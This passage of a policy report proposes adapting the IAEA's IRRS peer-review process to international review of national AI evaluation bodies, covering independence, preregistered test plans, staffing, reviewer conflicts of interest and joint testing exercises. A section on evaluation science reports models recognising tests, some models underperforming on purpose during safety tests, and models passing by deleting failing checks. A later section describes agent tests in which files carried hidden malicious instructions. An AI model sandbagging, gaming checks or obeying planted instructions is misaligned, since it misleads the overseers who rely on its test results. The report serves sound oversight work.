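| 4, independence | The government shall ensure that the body chooses its tests and reaches its conclusions without undue influence from developers, political offices or agencies that promote AI. | Developers can correct facts in a draft but cannot change its conclusions, and a log shows every change they requested. Staff stay out of work on a former employer's models for a fixed period. | The body softened a conclusion after a company or ministry complained, and the file gives no technical reason. An access agreement lets a developer stop a report from reaching the government. |
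| 18, staffing and competence | The body shall employ enough competent people for the number, type and risk of the models it has to evaluate. | A staffing plan starts from the releases the body expects. Each area of risk has a qualified lead and a deputy. Staff can explain and check contractors' work. | No biologist reviewed a conclusion about biological weapons. The body dropped tests because nobody was free before the release date. |
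| 25, review and assessment | The body shall assess each model against criteria it has fixed in advance, use all relevant information, and state the limits of its conclusion. It shall reassess when the model, its safeguards or the test methods change materially. | The file contains a dated plan, full logs and the settings that testers tried and rejected. Another team can follow the steps from the file to the conclusion. | A report finds no dangerous capability, but the file shows no serious attempt to bring one out. Testers tuned their prompts on the questions that produced the final score. |
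| 15, sharing of experience | The body shall analyse its own errors and the experience of other bodies, act on the lessons and pass them on. | The body withdrew a test after another institute found a flaw in it, and checked earlier results that relied on the test. | Staff know of a flaw but still use the test. Ministers received a wrong result and never received the correction. |

The independence criterion needed the largest change. A nuclear regulator normally has a legal right to the information it needs, so an operator cannot punish it by withholding documents. An AI tester that depends on a developer's consent for access lacks that protection. Its staff cannot create such a right, so the draft, like Requirement 4, makes the government responsible for independence. Reviewers could ask what the government would do if a developer withdrew access after an unwelcome report. If the government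 has no answer, they should address their recommendation to it.

The timing of the assessment also had to change. Requirement 25 ties it to the granting of a licence, and most countries have no licence for AI models, so the draft uses material changes as the trigger instead. A reviewer should expect the body to have defined "material" in writing before a developer facing a launch date disputes its meaning.

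A dated plan can help reviewers judge independence as well as method. NAAIMES describes preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start work on the model, as best practice. By comparing the plan with the final report, a reviewer can see which tests were dropped and which thresholds changed. Some changes will have good technical reasons, and the file should record those reasons. A change made soon after a meeting with the developer, with no recorded reason, calls for an interview.

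Suppose a body has 200 chemistry questions and has decided in advance that a score of 70% would be cause for concern. The network's rule of thumb is to hold back 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score, so the body sets aside 50 and tunes its prompts on the others. The model then answers 30 of the 50 correctly, a score of 60%. If the questions are a fair and independent sample, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. The true score could be above the threshold, so a report that called the model safely below it would not meet the third criterion, even though the testers had split their questions properly. NAAIMES warns that the percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

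Sharing experience can conflict with the need for secrecy. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian ministry responsible for the country's AI safety institute, argues that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. But a published question set can end up in a model's training data, and details of how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute therefore favours being open about aims and methods while withholding sensitive data. A reviewer should accept that a body keeps some details secret, provided its counterparts abroad receive the lessons another way.

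### Whether evaluation science is ready for a standard

A standard normally records what experienced people already know to work. Critics can argue that AI testers do not yet know what works, and that writing down current practice would lend authority to methods that may turn out to be wrong. The IAEA's own policy gives this argument some support. The IAEA expects "a certain level of maturity" before it starts a Safety Guide on a new topic. Where knowledge is limited, it prefers a Safety Report, which offers information and examples but lacks the standing of a standard.

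Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that evaluation methods are still unsettled. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare language models. Only about 16% of the studies behind them used statistical tests to compare results, so readers often could not tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, draws on the 2026 International AI Safety Report to argue that today's evaluations fall short. NAAIMES lists ways a model can score well without solving the task, such as finding the answers online or deleting the checks that its program fails. Some of these faults have known remedies, including cutting off internet access and reading the logs.

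Models that recognise tests are a deeper problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models are now old, and the study measured only whether they could spot a test when asked. A model that can do so may not behave differently as a result. However, there is some evidence that models do worse on purpose. According to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models have begun to underperform during safety tests.

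Testers can check whether a model mentions that it may be in a test. But NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this as an open line of research. A body could therefore follow all of the network's guidance, keep perfect logs and still report that a dangerous model is harmless. Foreign reviewers who use the same methods would probably miss the error too.

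Supporters of an early review can reply that much of GSR Part 1 has little to do with test methods. The IAEA separates technical requirements from those on management, policy and organisation, which it regards as generally independent of the technology. On this view, reviewers of an AI evaluation body could start with independence, staffing, records and conflicts of interest, and assess its test methods later.

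The reply works best for conflicts of interest. Reviewers can establish who led an evaluation, where that person used to work and who asked for changes to the report. They don't need to decide which prompt brings out the most from a model to do this. A body that lets a developer edit its conclusions has a serious fault even if its tests are good.

Record-keeping is also largely separate from the quality of the tests, and it matters more while methods are changing. If researchers find a better way to detect silent recognition, a body with complete logs may be able to re-examine old results. A body that kept only the scores would have to rerun its tests, and it may no longer have access to the model. But testers have to guess what later researchers will need, so reviewers can't expect a body to have saved data whose value nobody yet knew, though they can reasonably fault one that threw away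 a model's written reasoning.

The reply is only partly right about staffing. Reviewers can compare vacancies with the plan and confirm that a trained chemist checked the chemistry. But skill at elicitation has no generally recognised qualification, and reviewers cannot judge it without some idea of what good elicitation looks like. They could instead set a practical exercise, asking the body's staff to examine a model in which its makers have hidden a known capability. Missing the capability would show a weakness worth investigating, though finding it would not prove that the team could find one nobody had planted.

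An organisational review also carries the risk that readers will take praise for a well-run institute as praise for its results. The third draft criterion offers some protection because it requires the body to state the limits of its conclusions. Reviewers can check this even when they disagree about methods. For example, a report overstates its evidence if it concludes that a model did not recognise a test only because the model's output never mentioned being tested. Reviewers can catch that kind of overstatement now, but they are much less likely to catch a mistake that the whole field shares.

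It would make sense to write the standard in two parts. The first would contain a few "shall" requirements on independence, staff, records, conflicts of interest and honest reporting, which governments could leave unchanged for several years. The second would be a dated annex on test methods, which the network could revise every year. While the methods remain unsettled, reviewers should respond to a departure from the annex with a suggestion at most, and should not make one if the body can show that it has found a better method.

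## Requesting a review, preparing the self-assessment and choosing reviewers

The host does much of the work of an IRRS before the reviewers arrive. Good preparation lets the reviewers spend a short visit on the harder questions, but it takes months of staff time, which is one reason some regulators hesitate to ask for a review.

### From the request to the visit

A government sends its request to the IAEA's Deputy Director General for Nuclear Safety and Security, usually two to three years before it wants the review to take place. The IAEA encourages it to request the follow-up mission at the same time, which commits the host to a second visit before it knows the findings of the first. The IAEA then appoints a staff member as coordinator, and the host appoints a liaison officer. The liaison officer is not part of the review team but needs enough standing to get documents and people from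 other ministries.

A host can also ask for an information meeting, typically 12 to 18 months before the mission, to learn how much time and staff the preparation will take. Thailand's Office of Atoms for Peace (OAP) combined this meeting with a workshop on the self-assessment software before its February 2025 mission.

The preparatory meeting takes place six to nine months before the visit and normally lasts two days. The team leader and the coordinator agree the scope and dates with the host and check progress on the self-assessment. The two sides then sign terms of reference. Because the IAEA conducts every review in English, hosts with many documents to translate need the full nine months.

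The self-assessment may take nine months or longer, so the host has to start it before the preparatory meeting. Starting at the meeting would leave only four to seven months, because the reviewers must have the self-assessment two months before they travel.

At least two weeks before the mission, each reviewer sends the team leader written first impressions of the modules they will cover. The leader summarises these for the host just before the mission. This tells the host before the first interview where the reviewers see problems, which gives it time to find the right evidence but also to rehearse its answers.

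### The self-assessment

The IAEA's *Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety (eSARIS)* describes the web-based tool in which hosts answer the agency's standard questions. Some questions are about whether a rule exists, and others are about whether staff follow it. The IAEA says several organisations can edit the answers at once and track each other's changes. This would help a country with as many regulators as the United Kingdom.

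The IAEA launched the self-assessment software in 2013. The IAEA's *New Tool for Countries to Assess Their Safety Infrastructure Launched* describes an earlier revision of the questionnaire that cut the number of questions by 75%. The latest revision cut the number further, matched the questions more closely to the IRRS guidelines and added advice on writing complete answers, according to the IAEA's *Updated Self-assessment Tool Helps Countries Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety*. Egypt's regulator used the new version to prepare for a mission planned for 2026.

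Preparation still takes a lot of work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked foreign regulators that had recently hosted a repeat mission or a follow-up how it compared with their first. Nearly all of them had found the later mission at least as demanding (Gavrilas 2024, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation*). Several could not reuse their old answers without a major update, because the questions, the standards or their own regulations had changed. AI testers would face this problem sooner, so they would do better to keep a self-assessment up to date than to write a new one for each review.

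The initial action plan lists each weakness the host has found, the proposed improvement, who will carry it out and by when. It also sets priorities among the improvements. Reviewers can learn from what the plan covers. If it contains only small administrative fixes, the host may have few serious weaknesses, or it may not have looked for them thoroughly.

An AI version could pair questions in the same way. The body would first say whether it requires a dated test plan before its staff start work on a model, then supply the plans and reports from its last ten evaluations. If the rule exists but three of the ten plans were written after testing began, the body would say so in its self-assessment. Its action plan might make the head of testing responsible for approving each plan before anyone gets access to the model. The reviewers could then spend their time finding out why three teams had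 skipped the step.

If the material arrives late or is too poor to review, the IAEA can postpone the mission as a last resort. The coordinator makes that decision with the team leader, who must warn the host at the preparatory meeting that the visit depends on receiving good documents on time. Postponement is one of the few ways the IAEA can refuse a host something, but the threat is weak against a regulator that dreads the visit and may welcome a delay. An AI secretariat could announce each postponement with its reason and set a new date within a few months.

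### Why governments ask, and why some wait

European Union members request reviews partly to meet their ten-year obligation under the EU's nuclear safety directive. IAEA officials described the IRRS to NucNet as the "preferred choice" for doing so. Elsewhere, governments weigh the expected benefits against the work involved. They may want outside advice, a better reputation abroad or more public trust at home. A regulator may also hope that a foreign team will tell ministers something they have not accepted from their own officials, such as that the regulator needs more staff.

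The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports that some countries new to nuclear power tend to invite an IRRS mission only in the third phase of their programme, when a plant may already be under construction. If the mission then finds that the regulator lacks independence, the country may have to amend a law that has only just come into force. To encourage an earlier review, the agency offers a complementary mission that covers the actions from the first two phases.

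Governments setting up AI institutes have a similar reason to request a review early. An institute's first access agreements may determine whether a developer can delay or block a report, and those terms would be harder to change once the institute depended on the access.

### The American missions

A country with a large and experienced regulator can go a long time without a review. The United States did not host its first mission until October 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limited the review to operating power reactors because it thought a full-scope mission would be too burdensome. Twenty experts spent two weeks on the mission, mostly at the NRC's headquarters, and also visited a regional office and two power stations. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United States of America* (2010) lists Jukka Laaksonen of Finland as team leader and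 Kunihisa Soda of Japan as his deputy.

The team made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions, and recorded 25 good practices. Five experts returned in 2014 and closed one recommendation and 19 suggestions. The other recommendation was to have a way to review the effectiveness of the NRC's management system as a whole. The NRC completed it in June 2018, two years after sending the IAEA what it called its final update.

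In 2022 the commissioners who head the NRC told its staff to carry out a self-assessment and advise them on another mission. The staff sent them a comparison of options in September 2024. Gavrilas, the NRC's senior staff official, recommended a mission on radioactive materials, which would cover the fuel cycle, transport, waste, and the use of these materials in medicine and industry. Under this proposal, the United States would request the mission in 2027, complete the self-assessment in 2028 and host the team in 2029.

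The NRC staff wanted any mission that included reactors to wait until the early 2030s. They expected heavy licensing work through 2030 and thought taking people away from it could pose an unacceptable risk to the NRC's reputation. The materials option would also affect the many American states that regulate some radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC. The board that represents those states said a mission would place an undue burden on them and advised against taking part.

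The commissioners responded to the staff's paper in written votes. Hanson (2025) wanted a full-scope mission in 2030. He argued that hosting would support American leadership, increase confidence in the country's nuclear exports and show that the NRC accepted the scrutiny it recommends to others. He also noted that China would host a full-scope mission in 2025. Marzano likewise linked the NRC's reputation to its strong relationships with foreign regulators.

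Wright (2025), the NRC's chairman, preferred the materials mission and wanted to delay the request for three years so that the NRC could first introduce new processes under a 2024 law and a presidential order. He thought the reactor programme was changing too quickly for a review. Crowell (2025) agreed and doubted that the NRC had the money and staff for a full-scope mission.

*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) recorded the decision to delay on 18 November 2025. The staff should request a materials mission three years from that date and keep considering when a reactor mission might be appropriate. If the visit follows the request by the usual two to three years, the team will arrive between late 2030 and late 2031. By then, at least 16 years will have passed since an IRRS team last examined American reactor regulation, which the materials mission will not cover.

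Wright had a reasonable point, since reviewers who study a procedure just before the regulator replaces it may waste everyone's time. But a regulator rewriting its procedures under pressure to license faster is also more likely to make mistakes that outsiders could catch. In AI, someone could always argue for waiting, because testers will be changing their methods for years. An AI review scheme should therefore set its dates in advance and keep to them whatever changes are under way.

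The NRC staff also considered a mission devoted to new technologies, such as small reactors and advanced fuels, but the IAEA told them it could not support one. The IAEA designed the IRRS around types of facilities and activities, and its standards are not limited to new technologies. This is another reason to build a separate review for AI instead of adding AI to the IRRS.

One part of the American plan could make staff less frank with reviewers. The staff intended to write papers explaining where NRC rules differ from IAEA standards and why they protect the public equally well. Such papers save reviewers time, but Gavrilas adds that they would help staff prepare a "focused and consistent message" for interviews. Reviewers learn little from people who all give the same prepared answer, so a team that receives such papers should also interview staff who had no part in writing them.

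### Who reviews, and who pays

The IAEA recruits most reviewers through national regulators, which keep lists of staff they are willing to lend. A team typically has 12 to 21 experts, depending on how complicated the host's system is, and nobody from the host country may join. The leader has a deputy from another member state's regulator, and IAEA staff coordinate the work.

Ideally, at least half of the reviewers have taken part in an IRRS mission before, as reviewers or on the host's side. The team works in small groups, each with at least one experienced member. Reviewers also need good English, knowledge of the standards and an open mind about systems unlike their own.

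The coordinator and the host choose the team leader and deputy together, and the IAEA consults the host about the other members. Consultation can reveal a conflict of interest or a missing speciality, but it also gives the host some influence over who reviews it. Although the IAEA makes the selection, it would find a firm objection hard to overrule because the mission depends on the host's invitation. An AI secretariat could require hosts to give written reasons for any objection and keep a record of them, so that a later team could see whether a host had been rejecting critics.

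The host pays the team's travel costs, according to Gavrilas, and the reviewers' employers lose their time during the review. These costs are probably small compared with the cost of the host's own work, since the NRC staff found that the self-assessment and other preparation made the biggest difference between their options. For an AI review, if travel and hotels cost $7,000 per reviewer, a team of six would cost $42,000, about 0.4% of the American centre's $10 million annual budget. That might still deter poorer countries, but a shared fund could cover their costs. It would also spare reviewers any awkwardness about criticising a host that had paid for their travel.

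A greater worry is that reviewers may be lenient because they expect their own regulators to be reviewed one day, possibly by the same people they are now judging. Even without that fear, it is uncomfortable to criticise colleagues they often see at conferences. Leniency is also hard to detect. The team that reviewed the American regulator found 25 good practices and only two breaches of the standards, which may mean that the team was polite or that the regulator was one of the best in the world.

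The IRRS has some protection against leniency. An unmet Safety Requirement always leads to a recommendation, so a reviewer can tell the host that the standard required it. This helps less where a requirement leaves room for judgement, as most do. The IAEA's staff on the team also don't represent a national regulator that will later be reviewed. To test for leniency, an AI secretariat could compare the findings of reviewers whose own bodies were about to host a review with the findings of reviewers whose bodies were not, but with only a few reviews a year, a clear answer would take a long time.

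### How far AI could move before the team arrives

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, provides one way to estimate how far AI could advance during a long lead time. It rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months on a stricter measure, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time.

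If the doubling time stays constant at *d* months, the task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. The table gives this factor for the IRRS lead time and for a much shorter one.

| Doubling time | Growth in 4 months | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.6 times | about 300 times | about 5,100 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 64 times | 512 times |
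| 7 months | 1.5 times | about 11 times | about 35 times |

The larger numbers assume that a trend measured over a few years continues unchanged, so they are not forecasts. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours. Growth of 64 times from that point would give tasks of 1,024 hours, about half a working year, and nobody has a good test for that. The measure also covers software work, so it provides little direct evidence about biology or persuasion, and a model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

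Even the slowest row is a problem for an IRRS timetable. If task lengths grow elevenfold, many of the tests a body used when it requested the review will be too easy by the time the team arrives. The reviewers would have agreed their scope and chosen their specialists for work the body no longer does. A long lead time does less harm to the review of the body's legal independence and staffing rules, because these could be much the same as before.

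The IAEA runs a quicker service for countries where the regulation of radiation sources is weak or hardly exists. The IAEA's *Advisory Mission on Regulatory Infrastructure for Radiation Safety and Nuclear Security Guidelines* (2022) allows six to nine months from formal request to final report. A team of three to six experts and one to three IAEA staff, led by an IAEA staff member, visits for four or five days. The process is quicker partly because it leaves out nuclear reactors and the facilities that make and handle their fuel. A review of a single AI body would also be narrow, so a similar pace seems possible.

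| Step | IRRS | IAEA's quicker mission | Sketch for one AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request | 24–36 months before the visit | Six to nine months before the final report | 4 months before the visit |
| Self-assessment | Nine months or longer | Shorter questionnaire | Six weeks to update a standing version |
| Recruiting reviewers | After the parties settle the initial scope | From at least 3 months before the visit | 3 months before, from a standing pool |
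| Documents reach the team | At least 2 months before | At least 1 month before | 1 month before |
| Visit | 9–15 days | 4–5 days | 5 working days |

Including two months for the report, the AI schedule would take about six months. It works only if the body updates its self-assessment at least twice a year and the secretariat has reviewers ready to travel. Reviewers would have half as long to read as an IRRS team, so the secretariat should limit how many documents a host may send. The body should also give the team a list of every test it has changed since its last update, because the self-assessment is most likely to describe those tests wrongly.

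### How many reviewers ten bodies would need

If ten bodies each hosted a review every two years, there would be five reviews a year. Teams of six would fill 30 places a year, so each body would have to lend three people a year if they shared the work equally. If each reviewer needed a week to read the documents, a week for the visit and a week for the report, the reviews would take 90 weeks of work a year, or about two full-time posts across all ten bodies.

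That is a small amount of labour, but it has to come from people who are in short supply. Three reviewers are less than 3% of the UK institute's technical staff of more than 100. At a body with 15 technical staff, they would be a fifth, and they would probably be busy testing a new model. Small bodies could lend fewer people and contribute money instead.

A pool of exactly 30 would also be too small if nobody served more than once a year. After four reviews, only six people would be left for the fifth, and the secretariat would have to exclude any who worked for the host or had helped design its tests. With a pool of 45, it could choose the fifth team from 21 people.

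The IRRS rule of thumb is that half of each team should have taken part in a review before. That would require 15 experienced reviewers a year, but there would be none in the first year. The secretariat could begin with two trial reviews of willing hosts and invite people who have served on IRRS missions to advise on interviewing and writing findings. These advisers would recognize when a host is avoiding a question, though they could not judge a test of a model's chemistry knowledge.

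With ten bodies, it is also hard to keep them from reviewing each other. If all six members of a team come from different bodies, a pair of bodies can supply only one reviewer in two years without reviewing each other. The 45 possible pairs could therefore fill at most 45 of the 60 places in that time, so at least 15 pairs would have to exchange reviewers. If four members of each team came from other AI bodies and two from universities, national laboratories or regulators in other fields, the bodies would have only 40 places to fill. The secretariat could then arrange the teams so that no two bodies reviewed each other in that period. The outsiders would also be less likely to share the testers' habits.

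### Former employers, secrets and rival states

Nuclear regulators also hire from industry, but a reviewer's former employer is usually an operator in the reviewer's own country, and the host has no dealings with it. AI evaluation bodies around the world test models from the same few companies. A former OpenAI researcher who now works for one government would find OpenAI's models in the files of almost any other government's evaluation body. If the secretariat barred everyone who had worked for one of these companies, it would lose many of the people who best understand how to test a model.

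The secretariat could apply the rule to individual files instead of excluding people from the review. For two years after leaving a company, a reviewer would not read or discuss any evaluation of that company's models, and a colleague would take those files. Reviewers would also declare any shares they hold in AI companies, because staff often keep shares after they leave, and would stay away from a company's files for as long as they own its shares. A reviewer who is negotiating a job with a developer has a reason to go easy on a body that evaluated the developer's model leniently, so reviewers should agree not to hold such talks until the report is final.

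Security clearance could disrupt even a short schedule. The IAEA warns that visas and clearances may take a long time and can put a mission at risk. Nuclear hosts also withhold some subjects. The NRC staff, for example, planned to identify matters that reviewers would not see, such as those concerning weapons-grade material. For AI testers, the secret work may be the most important, because it includes tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

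Allied governments can sometimes share classified material under existing security agreements. The secretariat could keep a few reviewers with suitable clearances and let two of them read the secret files. They would tell the rest of the team only whether each file met the criteria. The other members would have to trust their judgment, and two people from close allies of the host might overlook the same problems the host does. Still, this would be better than having no outsider read the files.

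Rivalry between states may be the harder obstacle. Nuclear regulators have reviewed one another across political divides, and Nuclear Engineering International lists both Americans and Russians on the team that went to China in 2025. But an AI reviewer who read full test logs would learn how the host draws out a model's full capabilities, and perhaps how to defeat a developer's safeguards. A developer's access agreement may also forbid the body to show test results to foreigners. New agreements should allow for peer review. Where an agreement does not, or where the host and the reviewers' governments distrust each other, the team could begin with the files on evaluations of models that are already public. It could check the plans, staffing and reasoning in those files without seeing an unreleased model.

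### Which organisation could run the reviews

In an IRRS, the IAEA's coordinator helps settle the scope, recruits the team and decides whether the self-assessment is good enough. An AI secretariat would need to do the same, protect confidential files and be willing to refuse a powerful member. It would not need to be large. If each review took one coordinator four months, five reviews a year would require two coordinators and someone to manage documents and travel.

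The international network of AI testing bodies has the most relevant expertise and has already agreed guidance on testing. But its members would both host the reviews and control the secretariat, and a coordinator on loan from one member would find it hard to tell that member its self-assessment was not ready for review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run peer reviews of government policy for decades, and its permanent staff have no AI tests of their own to defend. However, China, Kenya and Singapore are not OECD members, and the latter two belong to the network.

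The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is to summarise research in annual reports that do not prescribe policy, and it may not deal with military uses. The Assembly asked neither body to review national testing bodies. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory group considered a full international agency for AI but did not recommend one at that stage.

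The panel could give a review scheme some credibility by proposing experts from countries outside the network, and the Dialogue could let those countries comment on the criteria. Neither looks suited to handling classified files or arranging a visit within four months. Governments could move faster by setting up a small office at the OECD, under an agreement that lets any country with a testing body take part. The network would supply most of the reviewers, and the office would choose among them and decide on postponements. Participants could ask an outside team to examine the office's work every few years to keep it from getting too close to its regular hosts, much as the IAEA opened its internal regulator to review in 2024.

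## Gathering evidence during the mission

An IRRS team arrives with the host's written account of its own system and has about a week to check it. Reviewers spend most of the second week on the report, so they have little time to make up for a badly chosen visit or an evasive interview.

### Two weeks on site

The IAEA's model programme for a first mission lasts 13 days, from a Sunday to the Friday of the following week. On Sunday afternoon, reviewers share their first impressions of the advance reference material and prepare their interviews. At the entrance meeting on Monday morning, the team leader outlines the plan to senior officials, and the host presents its system and its self-assessment results. The meeting is limited to half a day to leave time for interviews.

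Interviews begin that afternoon, with small groups covering different modules in parallel. On Tuesday, the team leader may visit the responsible ministry, and in the evening one group leaves for a nuclear power plant. The team makes its site visits by the fourth day so that it can use what it sees in its findings.

Each working day in the first week ends with a team meeting of about an hour. Reviewers report serious concerns, look for contradictions and agree what to ask the next day. If a reviewer studying inspection hears that two experienced inspectors have resigned, the colleague who covers staffing can ask about it the next morning. The team settles most of its findings by the first Saturday. In the second week, it discusses the draft with the host. The team leader presents the main observations to the head of the regulatory body at the exit meeting on the last Friday.

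This programme gives each reviewer about 20 hours of interviews, visits and observation before lunch on the first Thursday. On Friday, reviewers have to fit any further interviews around policy discussions and writing.

### What each source can show

Documents show what the regulatory body is supposed to do and whether it kept a record of doing it. A reviewer can compare a year's inspection plan with the inspection reports to find inspections that were missed. The documents may not explain why they were missed, and a neat report doesn't prove that the inspection was careful.

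Interviews help to fill those gaps. The IAEA wants them to be an exchange of views, in which reviewers start with a general question and ask narrower ones until they have evidence for the first answer. A reviewer might ask whether inspectors can stop dangerous work, then when one last did so, then how the inspector's manager reacted. Reviewers can put the same questions to ministries, technical support organisations and the companies the host regulates. If managers and inspectors answer differently, the reviewer learns something that would not be in a procedure manual.

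Direct observation shows how people apply procedures in practice. Reviewers can attend management meetings, safety committees and training sessions, but they usually observe inspections. An inspector with an excellent checklist may tick every box without examining the plant, or may let a plant manager talk them out of a finding. Reviewers need to know the background, because an inspector who ignores a fault today may have reported it last week.

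During a site visit, the team watches inspectors at work. It does not inspect the plant, and a few regulators could not judge a power station's safety in a day. The IAEA wants the plant's staff to know beforehand that the visit "is not an IAEA review of their facility". If a valve is leaking, the team looks at whether the inspector notices it and what he or she does next.

Reviewers also talk to the plant's managers about their relationship with the regulator, preferably without the regulator present, because a company may not want to complain in front of the people who grant its licence. In private, a manager might say that two inspectors interpret the same rule differently, or praise the regulator for never causing trouble. The praise should worry the reviewer more, since it may mean the regulator is too lenient. Companies have their own interests, so a reviewer should check such remarks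 against the files before relying on them.

### Where the method is weak

Reviewers use the self-assessment to plan their interviews, so an omission in it can become an omission in the review. They can ask about other topics, but they first have to suspect that something is missing. A team could spend two days checking a regulator's answers about planned inspections and never learn that the regulator makes no unannounced ones.

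The host also strongly influences what reviewers see. Its liaison officer supplies the list of organisations to visit and the detailed schedule. The IAEA considers one visit to each broad category of facility sufficient. This saves travel, but a country with a hundred radiotherapy departments can show the team its best one, and the inspectors there know that foreign colleagues are watching them.

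The timetable adds to the problem. In the model programme, reviewers hand in written preliminary findings on Wednesday afternoon, but those who visited the power plant don't brief the others until Thursday morning. The first draft of the findings therefore relies mostly on documents and interviews. Reviewers who have already written down a conclusion may then give too little weight to an observation that contradicts it.

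Missions take place in English, and the host provides the interpreters. A hesitant answer can sound confident after translation, and a plant manager may be less frank if the interpreter works for the regulator. The team leader and the host agree on which documents to translate, so most reviewers cannot read the rest. The IAEA would like as many reviewers as possible to speak a language of the host country, but for many languages this is hard to arrange.

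The host's liaison officer attends the daily team meetings. This lets the host correct misunderstandings before they reach the draft, but it discourages reviewers from repeating what a junior inspector told them in confidence.

An AI review could easily avoid some of these weaknesses. The evaluation body would send a complete list of its evaluations, and the reviewers would choose which files to examine. The secretariat would hire the interpreters. The review team would meet alone each evening before talking to the liaison officer.

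### Following one evaluation from start to finish

An AI evaluation body may complete only a few dozen evaluations a year, so reviewers could study one of them closely. They should choose one that ended several months earlier, because the developer will have had time to respond to it.

The reviewers would first establish which version of the model the developer supplied, whether its safeguards were on, and how long the testers had it. Next, they would read the dated test plan, the logs, the marking, and each draft of the report, including the developer's comments. Finally, they would find out who received the report and what they did with it.

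Reviewers who read the whole file in order can find faults that no single document shows. Suppose a developer gives the testers ten working days with a model, and they lose six of them to technical problems. They drop the longest and most demanding test and report that they found no dangerous capability. The plan was good, the logs are accurate and the conclusion is literally true, but a minister who reads it will not know that the test never took place. The body would fail the draft criterion requiring it to state the limits of its conclusions.

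After the evaluation body's warning, the developer may have delayed the release, added a safeguard or done nothing. A body without legal powers is at fault if it sent the warning to someone with no authority over the release or never asked what happened, but not if the developer ignored the warning. If the developer added a safeguard, reviewers should check whether anyone tested it.

Reviewers should also watch an evaluation in progress. For example, they could attend a meeting where testers decide whether a low score reflects the model's ability or a poor prompt. Reviewers would see whether a junior tester can question the team leader's explanation, and whether anyone mentions the developer's launch date as a reason to stop testing.

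Reviewers should interview developers without the evaluation body present. Developers could tell them whether the body's staff understood the model and whether the company learned anything new from the report. Reviewers should also approach a developer that has refused to work with the body. Testers who depend on a developer for access may also feel unable to speak freely, so reviewers should interview them without the developer or their own managers present.

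### The joint testing exercises

AI evaluation bodies already have some experience of working on each other's tests. Their international network has published three joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a proof of concept led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

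The third exercise, which appears to be the latest, tested AI agents. The European Commission announced the EU's part in it in July 2025, in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and the full report followed in January 2026. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list participants from every network member except the United States. They explain that the exercise was mainly meant to improve test methods, and that the models' scores mattered less.

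Singapore led one half of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. In others, a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Others were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password. Singapore ran the main tests, and people from the participating institutes marked the results in their own languages. Two further models also marked the results.

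The larger model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in about 14% to 35%. Each model had only one run per language, and translation errors caused some tools to fail, so small differences between languages mean little. The marking results are more useful to a reviewer. One automated marker disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, and both were usually more lenient. When the agent was instructed to move money out of stolen accounts, the automated markers classed the request as harmless.

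In the other half, the British, European and Australian institutes gave two open-source models 119 hacking challenges from two public collections. The models attempted each challenge ten times under a common set-up, and the institutes then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate but not the other's.

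Results also varied between attempts. Each model solved about half the challenges in the larger collection on some attempts but not others (49% for one model and 57% for the other). The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

### What repeated tests show about an institution

Good results in these exercises would not show that an institute is good at evaluation. Singapore ran the fraud and leakage tests for everybody, so the scores cannot show whether the Kenyan or French institute would have run them as well. Three institutes ran the hacking tests, but they had agreed on the set-up and used the results to compare models and settings.

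To compare institutes, the network would have to give several of them the same model and the same question, and let each choose its own method. If four of five institutes found a capability and the fifth missed it, reviewers would have a good reason to examine the fifth's methods. If all five found nothing, they might all be right, or they might share a fault, since many testers use the same software and public test sets. Reviewers would also need files and interviews, because even an institute that came first in every comparison might be choosing the wrong tests or softening its reports before ministers saw them.

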